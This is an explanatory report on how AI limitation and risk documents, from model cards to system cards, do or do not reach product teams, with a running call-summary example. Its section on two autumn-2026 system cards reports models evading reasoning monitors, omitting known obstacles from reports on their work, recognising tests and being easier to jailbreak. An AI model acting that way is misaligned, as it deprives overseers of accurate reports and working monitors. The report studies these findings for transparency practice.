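# Turning AI limitation and risk documents into usable knowledge inside technology companies

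## What limitation and risk documents are and who is meant to use them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) write down what their models do badly and what harm the models could do. Some of these texts are public, like the long reports released with new models, and others stay inside the company. A limitation document is a text, or part of one, that describes where a model or an AI product performs badly or where people should not use it. A risk document describes what harm could happen, how likely and severe it is, and what the company does about it. Many texts are both. The people who need this knowledge often work in a different department or company from the people who wrote it down.

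Suppose a company has a model that summarises text. The team that trained it tested it on several kinds of writing, found more errors in its summaries of conversations than of articles, and noted this in a sentence of the model's documentation. Another team at the company is building a feature for call centres. After each call, software transcribes the conversation and the model writes a short summary for the next support agent who opens the case. The feature ships in two weeks, and nobody on the product team has read the sentence about conversations.

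The company is invented, but Microsoft has published a similar warning. Its *Characteristics and limitations for Summarization*, an undated page for developers who rent its summariser as an online service, includes a warning that the document summariser may be less accurate on conversations and transcriptions because it was trained on texts such as news articles and legal documents. Earlier, the same page gives the reverse warning that accuracy may drop on documents and reports, because the training data for "the summarization feature" were mainly texts and transcripts between two participants. The two warnings probably concern different summarisers within one service, but a product manager who finds only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion about phone calls. Microsoft's *Azure AI Language*, a page in its catalogue of AI services, lists call-centre summaries among the uses.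 Companies do build such tools on other companies' models. Cisco, for example, offered summaries of contact-centre conversations that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo through Microsoft's cloud.

### Limitation, risk, failure and incident

Limitations, risks, failures and incidents are different things, and the call summaries provide an example of each. A limitation is something the model does badly in general, such as making more mistakes on conversations. A risk is harm that could follow, as when a support agent who trusts a wrong summary might promise a refund that the company has refused. A failure is a single occurrence, such as a call in which a customer turned down a replacement phone but the summary records that she accepted it. An incident is an event in which an AI system in use caused harm or nearly did. If the agent ships the phone and bills the customer, that is an incident, and it would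 still be one if the agent caught the charge just before it went out.

None of the four implies the next. A limitation in handling conversations carries little risk in a product that only handles articles, and a failure that a tester provokes before launch is not an incident. A risk can also exist without a limitation, because it can come from something a model does well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes the risk that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

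Companies decide for themselves what counts as an incident, often with security in mind. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, its Security Response Center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Staff classed 28% of cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13% as "AI-derived harm". The most common subjects were malicious use, weapons-related risks and command injection. A mistaken summary of a phone call would probably not get far in that process, even though it is the incident that matters to the customer with the unwanted phone.

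### The main kinds of document

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which Mitchell and colleagues formally published in 2019, proposed a standard record for each model. The record was meant to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). Google Cloud and the model-sharing site Hugging Face adopted the format, while IBM and Microsoft developed their own. As models later became more general, the documents grew. For *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (2026), Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected 22 model and system cards in September 2026 and counted roughly 476,000 words in total. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or some two hours of reading each.

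| Document | Who writes it | When | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developers | At the model's release | Developers choosing a model; regulators |
| System card | The company behind the model | At a major release | Researchers, policymakers, large customers |
| Transparency note | Microsoft, for its own AI services | While the service is on offer | Customers who build on the service |
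| FactSheet | Several roles in turn | Throughout the model's life | Varies, with a version for each audience |
| Risk assessment | The product team | Before development or release | The team itself and internal reviewers |
| Risk register | A central risk or compliance team | Continuously | Managers and the owners of each risk |
| Red-team report | Specialist testers, in-house or hired | Mostly before release | The product team and release reviewers |

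A model card is a short structured description of one model. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the original card's nine headings, which cover basic facts about the model, its intended use, factors that may affect its results, performance measures, testing data, training data, test results, ethical questions, and warnings and advice. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break the results down by groups of people and by conditions that matter in the model's field. For the summariser, that would mean separate scores for articles and phone calls, which the call-summary team lacks. The purpose was to let somebody choosing between candidate models compare them on more than one overall score. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* also reports a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better than the people whom a model's outputs affect.

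A system card is a long report that a company issues with a major model release, covering tests of abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Anthropic opens the summary of its September card with dangerous capabilities, followed by the model's skill at cyberattacks and its handling of sensitive requests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a part-by-part commentary on the November successor, suggests that the newer card follows a similar order, with a later part on agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own. All this is useful for judging whether a company should release a model at all, but the opening chapters are not written for someone who wants to know about summaries of phone calls.

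Transparency notes are closer to product work. In its note on the summariser, Microsoft addresses "you as a system owner", meaning the customer who builds something on the service, and advises them to test it on their own scenario. Microsoft also advises against relying on the summariser for real-time safety alerts, such as a signal to switch off heavy machinery, or where it could affect a person's access to credit, housing or a job. Microsoft is replacing the name "transparency note" for some products. On 17 February 2026 it retired the note for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, and moved the contents into an "application card". A "platform card" serves the same purpose for services that developers build on. But Microsoft (2026) still had a transparency note, dated August, for people who use Copilot with a personal account, so a product manager can find much the same kind of document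 under two names.

IBM's FactSheet differs from the others mainly in how people write it. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of facts about a model or service that grows as the work goes on. The business owner enters the purpose, the data scientist the training and testing, an independent validator the checks, and the operations engineer what happens after launch. Before anyone drafts a template, the team responsible for FactSheets interviews the people who will use them and asks which decisions they have to make. The method starts with these interviews because developers in an earlier study found it hard to know what information their readers would need. In that study, *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) asked nine developers at IBM to fill in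 a 39-question FactSheet, and later gave six of them a version with ten questions. The tenth question was about the circumstances in which the model performs poorly, which is what the call-summary team needs to know.

The remaining three are risk documents and mostly stay inside the company. In a risk assessment, a team identifies what could go wrong with a system and judges how serious it is. According to Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, an impact assessment also covers the consequences for people and communities, and development teams typically carry it out for themselves before they start building. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about a planned product, and a tool then directs them to the requirements that apply. Products that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant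 injury or restrict human rights get a closer "Sensitive Uses" review, which call summaries for a phone shop would probably not need. Microsoft received nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 of them got the closer review.

A risk register is a running list of risks, usually with a rating, an owner and a planned response for each. Microsoft's nearest equivalent is a central catalogue of dozens of legal and policy risks, which teams use in their risk assessments. It lists kinds of risk more than problems with any one product. When Microsoft starts using another company's AI application, its teams record the application's intended uses and known limitations in a separate internal registry.

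Testers write a red-team report after red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave before its users encounter the failure. Microsoft distinguishes red teaming, which looks for ways a system can break, from systematic measurement, which finds out how often it does. A red-team report on the summariser might include a striking example of a reversed refusal but no figure for how many calls in a thousand produce one.

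### Writers, readers and user-facing teams

In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 studies of how such documents work in practice. They sort the people involved into producers, who write the documents, and consumers, who use them. Engineers and data scientists are often both. Designers, user researchers and product managers appear mainly as consumers, who "might rely on this documentation" to shape products and explain them to the public. Winecoff and Bogen also point out that a component can behave differently once it is part of a larger system. In the call-summary feature, for example, the speech recogniser makes its own mistakes before the summariser gets any text. The model team may never have tested that combination, but the product team will see it every day, so product teams have a reason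 to write documentation as well as read it.

User-facing teams are the designers, user researchers, product managers, writers, and sales and support staff who shape what users encounter. The best evidence on what they want to know about a model's limits comes from *Designerly Understanding* (Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of 23 user-experience design practitioners. The participants' task was to think of a feature to help a social media company's users, who kept sharing articles they hadn't understood. The company had already paid for a summarisation model. For information, the participants had an adapted version of Microsoft's transparency note and 20 example texts with the model's summaries.

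Liao and colleagues found four purposes for which designers wanted to understand the model, and each one corresponds to a decision about the call summaries:

- Designers wanted to generate ideas and throw out the risky ones. Closing a complaint automatically on the strength of a summary is an idea to throw out, if you know that the model is weak on conversations.
- They wanted "conditional designs", which work differently where the model works differently. The product could show a summary after a short call and put the full transcript first after a long or heated one.
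- They wanted to tell users about the model. Support agents need to hear that a summary can get an agreement backwards, preferably at the point where they read it.
- They wanted to negotiate with their own colleagues on users' behalf. A designer who can point to a known weakness is in a better position to ask for another round of testing before launch.

The study covered designers in an exercise of about half an hour, so it is better evidence of what they look for than of what they do at work. It did not include sales or support staff, but their decisions plausibly depend on the same knowledge. A salesperson has to decide whether to promise accurate call notes, and a support worker has to decide whether a complaint is a one-off or part of a pattern.

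### From a finding to a product decision

For the sentence about conversations to change the product, several people have to act. A tester makes a finding and someone puts it in a document. A reader on the product team comes across it and works out what it means for phone calls. The team then turns it into a failure case, a record of one kind of failure with an example input and output, the conditions, a measured rate, the consequence and a response. The case goes into a failure collection, a searchable store that several teams add to and draw on. Finally someone consults the collection when there is a decision to make. Knowledge can drop out at every handover:

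- Between finding and document, people forget. Hind and colleagues describe a data scientist who needed several hours over two days to reconstruct how the training data for one model had changed, and that was a table of 25 columns and 1,000 rows. Chmielinski and colleagues warn of the same loss when teams write their documentation after development. Some of the IBM developers were also uneasy about recording facts that might reflect badly on their data or testing.
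- Between document and reader, the trail gets long. In its note on contact-centre summaries, Cisco refers readers to Microsoft's note for details of the underlying service. In the Copilot application card, Microsoft refers readers who want more on the limitations of AI-generated content to two further documents, one of them an Anthropic system card.
- Between reader and failure case, the wording may be too general to use. "Lower accuracy" could mean that a summary leaves out the customer's postcode or that it turns a refusal into a yes. A tester can't check for either without knowing which to look for.
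- Between failure case and collection, the case can stay in one team's bug tracker, and the next team to summarise conversations starts from nothing.
- Between collection and decision, nobody may think to search in the week before launch. Or the company has replaced the model since, and the measured rate describes a system that no longer exists.

Some products need few of these handovers. The team behind Copilot Health, Microsoft's service for health questions, worked with the company's Office of Responsible AI and identified the risk that people leave out important details, such as a long flight before calf pain. By Microsoft's account, the same team then designed the product to ask follow-up questions. In the call-summary case, the people who identified the risk and the people who could change the product work in different teams, and their only link is a sentence that the first team wrote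 and the second has not read.

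## What the documents say about failures and what they leave out

In the call-summary example, somebody had at least written the sentence about conversations, but most models a company can download come with no such statement. The best numbers come from Hugging Face, where hobbyists and large companies post models and can attach a model card to each one. The cards are public, so researchers can count what is in them.

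### Counts of public model cards

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, surveyed the site as it stood on 1 October 2022. Of its 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card. A program searched the cards for keywords that mark each kind of section. It found a section on limitations in 17.4% of the cards and a section on training in 74.3%. So only about one model in thirteen had a section on its limitations.

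Popular models were better documented. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, and 39% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models had a limitations section. Product teams are most likely to choose from these 100 models, but most of the cards still had no limitations section.

Those figures describe the site just before ChatGPT came out. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) got a worse result from a later and much larger count in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They collected all 461,181 cards on Hugging Face in July 2024, searched for a wider set of words, including "bias", "misuse" and "safety", and found a section on risks or limitations in 14% of the cards. They then checked what those sections contained.

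| Model cards on Hugging Face, July 2024 | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a section on risks or limitations | 64,116 | 14% |
| Cards where that section has real content | 9,668 | 2% |
| Cards left after removing copies of the same text | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Almost 53,000 of the sections still held the default template, with its prompt for details of the risks. A keyword search counts a blank template as a risk section, so 14% greatly overstates how many developers wrote something, and about 2% is a better estimate.

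The same doubt applies to the 17.4% from 2022, but for a different reason. Rao and colleagues re-examined that older set of cards and found only 367 risk sections without content. However, about 95% of the sections were already exact duplicates, and only 322 cards had original text on risks. Between the two dates, the number of cards grew fourteenfold, while the share with original text on risks fell from 1% to 0.6%.

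Rao and colleagues suspect this happened because many newer models are fine-tuned versions of older ones. A developer trains an existing model a little further and keeps the original's risk section. A fine-tuned model probably inherits many of the original's weaknesses, so copying the section isn't always a mistake. But further training can also remove a weakness or add one. If a developer fine-tunes a news summariser on phone calls, the old warning about conversations may no longer hold, and a reader can't tell from the copied card whether it does.

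A smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), had more encouraging results. It scored 100 Hugging Face cards and found that roughly 60% addressed out-of-scope uses, the things people shouldn't do with the model. This more likely reflects a sample of models with better documentation than usual than such a large improvement in practice in a year and a half. Over 90% of the cards described the computing power the model needs, which would be surprising in a random draw from a site where the average card in 2022 had 191 words. Even in this sample, technical description was more common than warnings about use.

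### What the limitation sections contain

A limitations section can still be useless to someone who has to design or test a product. Liang and colleagues used a program to group the sentences in these sections by subject. Limits of the data, such as poor coverage of some topic, came up in 30.1% of the filled-in sections, and limits of the model itself in 27.2%. Disclaimers appeared in 11.6%, but in 89.2% of the limitations sections for the 100 most downloaded models. A typical disclaimer, "not intended for production", may protect the developer, but it doesn't help a tester learn what goes wrong.

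Some of the statements about models were much more useful. One recurring example was a maximum input length, such as 1,024 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is about 750 English words. A ten-minute phone call can easily contain twice that many. If the call-summary team used such a model and the software cut off the excess, the model would never receive the end of the call, where customers tend to accept or refuse things. The team can work this out from the limit before running any tests.

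Readers might also look for weaknesses in the test results. According to Liang and colleagues, the evaluation sections mostly gave a single score for a whole test set. Such a score can hide a group of cases on which the model does badly, and most developers left out the separate results for different groups that the original model card called for.

Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract every risk from each of the 2,672 original risk sections as a short phrase with a verb and an object. On a sample of 50 cards, its judgements agreed with a human reader's 90% of the time. Software then removed near-duplicates, leaving 3,588 phrases. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and kept the most informative version of each risk, which left 2,863.

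Many of the phrases are vague, such as "makes mistakes", "generates confusion" and "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". Others are specific enough to check quickly. One developer warned about texts longer than 128 tokens, another about images with blotches from JPEG compression, and another about an emotion classifier that did badly on fear. Rao and colleagues conclude that a statement of risk should at least include the situation in which the harm might occur. This seems right, but it is a minimal requirement. "Summaries of conversations contain more errors" would meet it, although the call-summary team would still have to find out how many errors and of what kind.

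In *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej asked what a model card ought to contain. They derived 43 requirements from 26 guidelines on AI ethics (25 research papers and a European Commission checklist), three proposed forms of documentation (including IBM's FactSheets) and three earlier studies of model cards. They then checked ten real cards against these requirements. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models that were trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

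All ten cards covered the quality of the data, the training and the test results. Six had some assessment of the risks of using the model, and four of those were from the praised group. None explained how the developers would keep checking accuracy after release. The cards also contained hardly any descriptions of the factors that influence accuracy, even though the original model card has a heading for them. This is the worst gap for the call-summary team, because whether a text is an article or a conversation is one of those factors. Ten cards are too few for meaningful percentages, but the selection favoured good documentation, so a gap in this group is probably common elsewhere.

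Puhlfürß and colleagues list fairness among the subjects that developers overlook, along with explainability and users' autonomy, yet discrimination and toxic content make up the largest group of risks in the Risk Catalog. These findings can both be true because a one-sentence warning that a model may be biased is easy to include, and developers often copy it from an older model's card. Explaining which groups the model treats worse, and what the developers did about it, requires designing and running tests.

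This may be why developers find the limitations section so hard to write. Hugging Face surveyed its users about model cards, and Liang and colleagues report that users found the sections on limitations and uses the most difficult. Lack of time is a weaker explanation. In an experiment, a Hugging Face employee with a research background wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each card of roughly 600 words took about 40 minutes. Over the next three weeks, downloads of these models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models whose cards were unchanged.

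The experiment shows that a competent outsider can fill in a card quickly, and that people may prefer models that have one. It doesn't show that the new cards helped anyone avoid a failure. Nobody can measure in 40 minutes how often a model gets a refusal wrong. If the developer hasn't run that test, the accurate entry is "unknown", but readers can't tell from a blank template whether the answer is unknown or the developer didn't bother to fill it in. Rao and some of the same colleagues have also built RiskRAG, a tool that drafts risk sections from other models' cards and from reports of past incidents.

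### Developers' lists and recorded harms

Even a developer who fills in the section carefully may list the wrong things. To check for this, Rao and colleagues compared the cards with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI systems caused harm or failed. Contributors submit news reports, and volunteer editors review them. In January 2025 the database held 869 incidents from 4,406 reports.

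The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the risks and the incidents into the same seven categories. They ran it three times on each entry and counted a category only if it came up at least twice. On a sample of 50 risks, its sorting matched human judgement in 84% of cases. Some categories overlap, so small differences between the columns below mean little.

| Kind of risk or harm | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
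|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limits of the system itself | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

The two subjects that developers write about most account for just over half of the incidents, so developers are right to be concerned about them. The large gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. In one, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The closest thing to a warning that Rao and colleagues cite from the catalog is the phrase "outputs realistic faces", from the card of a model that makes videos. The phrase is accurate and relevant, but it doesn't give anyone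 enough information to plan a defence against fraud.

The incident column is also biased, because the database depends on what newspapers report. Newspapers are likely to report a fake video of a politician but not a thousand call summaries with small mistakes, even if those mistakes cost customers more money in total. So 22% is a poor estimate of the share of all AI harm that comes from malicious use. The developers' column is skewed too. Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions, including copies, so a paragraph that a thousand developers pasted into their cards counts a thousand times.

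It is also unclear how much a model's developer could have foreseen. Fraud depends on what people do with a model once it is part of a product, which the product team usually knows more about. For example, a caller might tell a support agent, "Your colleague already confirmed my identity this morning." If the model's summary of the call records this as a fact, the next agent may skip the security check. The developer of a general summariser would be unlikely to think of including this in a model card, but someone who has worked in a call centre might think of it at once.

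Overreliance, where people trust an output they should have checked, hardly appears in either column. Researchers take it more seriously. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, and 7% of those risks fall under overreliance and loss of human agency. The low figure for incidents may partly come from how they are sorted. When an agent trusts a wrong summary and bills the customer for a phone, a journalist would probably report that the AI made a mistake, and the case would end up under system failures. A designer would also want to know what the agent did, because the designer can change how the summary looks on the agent's screen.

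### Two system cards from autumn 2026

People with few resources write most Hugging Face model cards. The large AI companies test their models far more thoroughly and publish long system cards, so their statements about failures should be better. A fair check is how much of a failure case a product team could fill in from one of these statements.

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and the executive summary reports several results that got worse. OpenAI released its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the seven findings at the start of that card. The table includes three statements from Anthropic's summary and two from OpenAI's list.

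| Statement | Condition | Rate | Consequence for a user | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses less often than Opus 5 | Single messages, mainly about illegal substances | "Slightly lower" | None | None |
| Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations | Conversations of several turns | "Regressed" | None | None |
| Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models in the test | Work as an agent, without the extra safeguards that customers get | A ranking | None | Anthropic adds safeguards in its products |
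| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol became easier to talk out of their safeguards | High-risk requests | "Regressions" | None | OpenAI changed which requests the models refuse |
| GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning | "Some tests" | "Better" | None | None |

The documents are strongest on the conditions under which failures occur, especially in Anthropic's summary. "Conversations of several turns about surveillance" is far more precise than "makes mistakes", and a team could start writing test conversations from it. The failure rates are given as comparisons with another model. These can help a team that already uses Opus 5 and is considering an upgrade decide which old tests to run again. A team choosing its first model can't tell from "slightly lower" whether to expect one bad answer in ten or one in ten thousand.

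None of the five statements mentions a consequence for users, and it would be hard for Anthropic or OpenAI to supply one because the consequences depend on the product. Weaker handling of surveillance requests hardly matters in a tool that summarises calls about broken phones. In a dating app, it could let someone use several innocent-looking messages to get help finding out where a match lives. The people who run the app have to work out that consequence themselves.

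A summary shouldn't be expected to include everything, since the chapters after it describe the tests. But a full system card is long, so somebody with a product to ship is likely to read only the summary, which lists the directions in which the model has changed.

The third statement in the table probably overstates how often a customer would see the failure. Anthropic tested the model in its coding tool and in tasks where it operates a computer, without the additional safeguards it uses in production. This is a sensible way to learn about the model itself. In the same tests, Anthropic also reports, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks, and with tasks that have both good and bad uses, more often than any other model. Both results may well come from the same tendency to comply with requests. If so, that tendency might lead a security company to prefer this model, while a bank's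 support team would avoid it.

OpenAI responded to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, by changing which requests the model refuses. This matters to user-facing teams because some customers may now get refusals that they didn't get before. For example, a support worker at a firm that sells cleaning chemicals would want to know whether the model now refuses questions about mixing products. According to Mowshowitz, the change only partly made up for the model's lost resistance to jailbreaks.

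OpenAI also found that both new models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they report on their work. Of the seven findings on OpenAI's list, this is probably the one an ordinary office user is most likely to encounter. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it is being tested. If a model behaved better in tests than in use, every measured failure rate would be too low, including those OpenAI measured correctly. Mowshowitz expects test scores to become more misleading over time for this reason. It is much less clear how large the effect is for everyday failures, such as a bad summary, since a model has little to gain from summarising well only in tests.

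Many people who sell or support a product will see the launch announcement before they see either card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) has a list of improvements near the top, which reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated test of behaviour. It also reports better resistance than Opus 5 to prompt injection, where hidden text in a document or web page gives the model instructions. The same passage says "though it still has limits", where "it" seems to mean Anthropic's testing, although a hurried reader could take it to mean the model. Either way, a salesperson who had read only this passage would have good reason to tell a customer that the new model is safer. Someone who had read the card's summary would want to ask what it is safer at, and that question would be just as consistent with Anthropic's results.

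### What public cards cannot show about internal documents

A company can know much more about its models than it publishes. Rao and colleagues say their catalog leaves out internal company records, and the other counts of Hugging Face cards have the same limit. These studies are good evidence that a team that downloads a model will usually find little about its failures, but weak evidence about what a team at a large company could find out from colleagues.

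Some companies appear to have fuller documents than the ones they publish. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 links to a file whose name begins "Redacted Risk Report", so presumably some employees can read an unredacted version. Microsoft's internal registry of other companies' AI applications also suggests that fuller documents exist. Companies have reasons to be franker in private, because attackers can use a precise public statement of how to make a model fail, and competitors can quote an embarrassing failure rate in their sales material.

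But internal documents could also be worse. Developers of a model that never leaves the company have no public audience to satisfy, and a small team may see no reason to write a card for it. They may also be as uneasy about recording unflattering facts as some at IBM were. And a longer document may still not cover the right subject. Anthropic cites its risk report on questions such as the chance of catastrophic harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Even if the unredacted version covers those questions very well, it may not mention phone calls.

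To find out, someone would have to sample the failures that a company's testers and support staff already know about and check how many appear in the documents its product teams can open. That would measure the gap between what the company knows and what it has written down, which counting public cards can't do. The difference affects whom the call-summary team can ask. If the team downloaded its model and the card is blank, there may be nobody who knows how the model handles conversations. If colleagues built the model, the person who ran the tests may still have the scores in a spreadsheet.

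## Why user-facing teams find the documents hard to use

Even a card with a full limitations section might not help the call-summary team much. In a 2023 study, Liao and colleagues gave 23 practitioners such a document, asked them to design something with the model it described, and recorded where they got stuck. The model was simpler than most that a company would choose today, but the participants' difficulties had little to do with its age.

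### An hour with a transparency note

Seventeen of the participants were designers, three were researchers and three were product managers. Most worked for one large technology company. Each interview took about an hour, and participants had up to 25 minutes of it to sketch a feature for the social media company whose users shared articles they hadn't understood.

The model summarised each article by picking out the three sentences that best conveyed its main idea, and returned each one with its position in the text and a relevance score. The adapted note described what the model did, what Microsoft intended it for, what it shouldn't be used for, and which kinds of text made it less accurate. After sketching, participants got a list of design questions and a list of possible harms, each tied to a technical weakness. For example, the model may favour sentences from the beginning of an article,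 which could hide perspectives that appear later.

This material helped participants. Seventeen designed a feature that shows a summary with the shared article, seven explored ways to nudge users to understand an article before sharing it, and four discussed helping users write their own summary. Some did more than one. One designer restricted the feature to factual articles and added a link to the original, a notice that AI had produced the text and a way to report mistakes. When they read the list of harms, seven participants started working out harms specific to their own designs.

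Yet only five of the 23 participants said they understood the model well, and those five may not have been the best informed. Three of them were among the six participants with little or no experience of designing AI features, and two were among the other 17. Five of the six inexperienced participants had skipped the step of looking through several of the example summaries, compared with only two of the other 17. These groups are too small to prove much, but a company that asks its staff whether a model's documentation is clear should probably expect some of the most satisfied answers from people who have looked at the model least.

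### Four goals and what was missing for each

Liao and colleagues traced the participants' questions to the four goals: finding ideas and dropping the risky ones, making designs that vary with conditions, telling users about the model, and negotiating with colleagues. The note was useful for all four goals but not sufficient for any of them, for somewhat different reasons.

Fourteen participants came up with several ideas and then narrowed them down. To choose among them, they had to know what a failure would look like to a user, but the limitations section covered only accuracy. An accurate summary can still be too long for its place on the screen, read like three unconnected sentences, or arrive too slowly. One designer considered making the summary an extra step for users, but realised that this step would be "literal nonsense" if the model was unreliable. The designer had to go through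 the examples to judge the model's reliability. Others asked for a general description of the outputs, such as their usual length and whether the sentences mostly come from the start of an article.

Nine participants wanted the product to behave differently under different conditions. The note listed a few, such as conversations, texts with errors, and texts taken from lists, tables or charts. Participants also wanted to know about long articles, opinion pieces and informal language, and tried to infer this from the examples. The designer who restricted the feature to factual articles based that decision on a few outputs and described it as an assumption. Twelve participants asked about the training data, often hoping to infer more conditions from it. Six wanted separate test results for different kinds of article. A product manager explained that the product could leave out some topics if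 accuracy on them was 20%, but a team can't make that decision when the note gives accuracy only as "lower".

Not every condition in the note needs its own design, since a product that keeps changing its behaviour is confusing to use. One participant ignored the warning about charts because few people on such a site would share chart-heavy articles. Another had seen a bad summary of a travel article and decided it didn't matter much, because misinformation about travel is less serious. Both decisions were probably reasonable, and both depended on knowing the users.

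Ten participants tried to tell users about the model's limitations. They had the information but lacked a suitable way to present it. The product manager who asked for a figure considered a pop-up saying that the feature was a preview with certain limitations, with a link to the documentation. This would send users to the same document, which they would have even less time to read.

To help them negotiate with colleagues, five participants asked whether the company could adapt the model to its own data and whether the provider planned improvements. The note didn't cover either. The list of harms was more useful here because it separated the technical causes. A designer who knows that one harm comes from the model's bias toward opening sentences can raise that with an engineer, but a warning that "the summaries may mislead people" is hard for anyone to act on.

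### How the same people learn about models at work

In the same interviews, twelve participants said that they or their teams frequently worked with other companies' models in their jobs. About half had read some form of documentation, often just notes from a product manager or developer. One complained that the writers were "explaining very complex things" and that most of the documentation was plain text. Those who had worked with data scientists tended to prefer asking one, since a data scientist can answer a designer's specific question.

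Many participants had no direct way to try a model, even one that their own company had built. Instead, they saw a data scientist or a seller demonstrate it with examples somebody else had chosen. Two participants got around this by putting together their own inputs and having engineers run them. In large companies, the product manager had often defined the feature before the designers joined. One designer mapped out an ideal customer journey before learning that the technology couldn't support all of it.

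Trying a model has become much easier since then. The call-summary designer can paste a transcript into a general-purpose chatbot and read the summary a few seconds later. This is worth doing, but it can mislead. If the model gets a refusal wrong in one call out of 200, a designer who tries ten transcripts has about a 95% chance of seeing no such mistake, and may conclude that the problem doesn't exist. This test also leaves out the product's own instructions and the errors of its speech recogniser.

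### From "lower accuracy" to an unwanted phone

The participants' note included Microsoft's true and useful warning that the model "might produce output with lower accuracy" on conversations and transcriptions. Accuracy here presumably means how often the model picks the right sentences across many such texts.

For example, an agent might offer to send a replacement phone for 40 euros and explain the warranty and delivery time in several complete sentences. The customer answers, "No, leave it." A model that looks for sentences with the main idea could easily choose the offer, the warranty and the delivery time and leave out the refusal, which has almost no content. The next agent to open the case would then read the summary as an order, even though all three of its sentences are exact quotations.

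To predict this mistake from the warning, a designer has to know the input (a very short refusal), the screen (a summary with no transcript next to it) and the user (an agent who can bill customers). A change to any of these changes the outcome. If the customer had said "I don't want the replacement phone", the model might have picked that sentence. If the screen showed the end of the transcript, the agent would probably notice the refusal. If the user were an analyst searching for calls about replacement phones, the same summary would work well. The warning was written for every customer of a general service, and so without any of this information.

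Liao and colleagues reach much the same diagnosis. Their participants had little trouble understanding the text but struggled to apply it to their own users and product, so the researchers don't blame a lack of machine learning expertise. For instance, the list of harms included a warning that the model may do worse on less structured articles. To use this, participants had to work out what kind of person shares such articles and what could happen to that person. One designer worried that the neatly structured articles with good summaries might be mostly clickbait, in which case the feature would help the wrong articles.

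More detail from the provider would solve only part of this. Separate test results for phone calls would let the team decide whether the problem was worth several weeks of work. But somebody on the product team would still have to find out what an agent does with a summary that leaves out a refusal.

### Whether a better card would be enough

A competing explanation is that the documents are badly written for anyone outside machine learning. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) found good support for this in *Interactive Model Cards*. They worked with a model that labels a sentence as positive or negative in tone. They first interviewed ten experts in AI development, language technology and ethics, all of whom doubted that an analyst without training in the field would understand a standard model card or know what to do with it.

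The researchers then gave the model's existing documentation on Hugging Face to 20 such analysts from industry, including a finance director and several business analysts. Almost half of them couldn't correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way but couldn't predict the kind of answer it would give, and one mistook the dataset for the model. Even some of those who got it right were guessing. Readers were confused partly because they had to combine two cards, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned version.

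The alternative was a single page with a plain summary, definitions and warnings. Analysts could type in their own sentences, disagree with the model's answer, or see how well the model did on sentences that mentioned particular groups of people. If a group had too few sentences for a reliable result, the page showed an alert. Eighteen of the 20 found this page easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use something like it in their daily work.

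These results probably overstate the value of interaction. Everyone saw the standard card before watching a demonstration of the new one, so they already knew more about the model by then. The new card also had clearer language and a better layout, and the analysts preferred it with or without the interactive parts. Crisan and colleagues point out that a developer could add the summaries and warnings to an ordinary card, which would be much cheaper than building a new tool and might provide much of the benefit. One analyst reported losing patience after 30 to 40 seconds if information was hard to find, so the order of the information matters too.

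A better card was least helpful for the decisions that matter most for limitations. The page included example sentences meant to prompt thought about ethical problems, but only four analysts said these could start a discussion. On the section about unintended uses, one asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" Four found the text, charts and options too much. Two opposed more detailed guidance on ethics and safety because they thought it could create a false sense of security.

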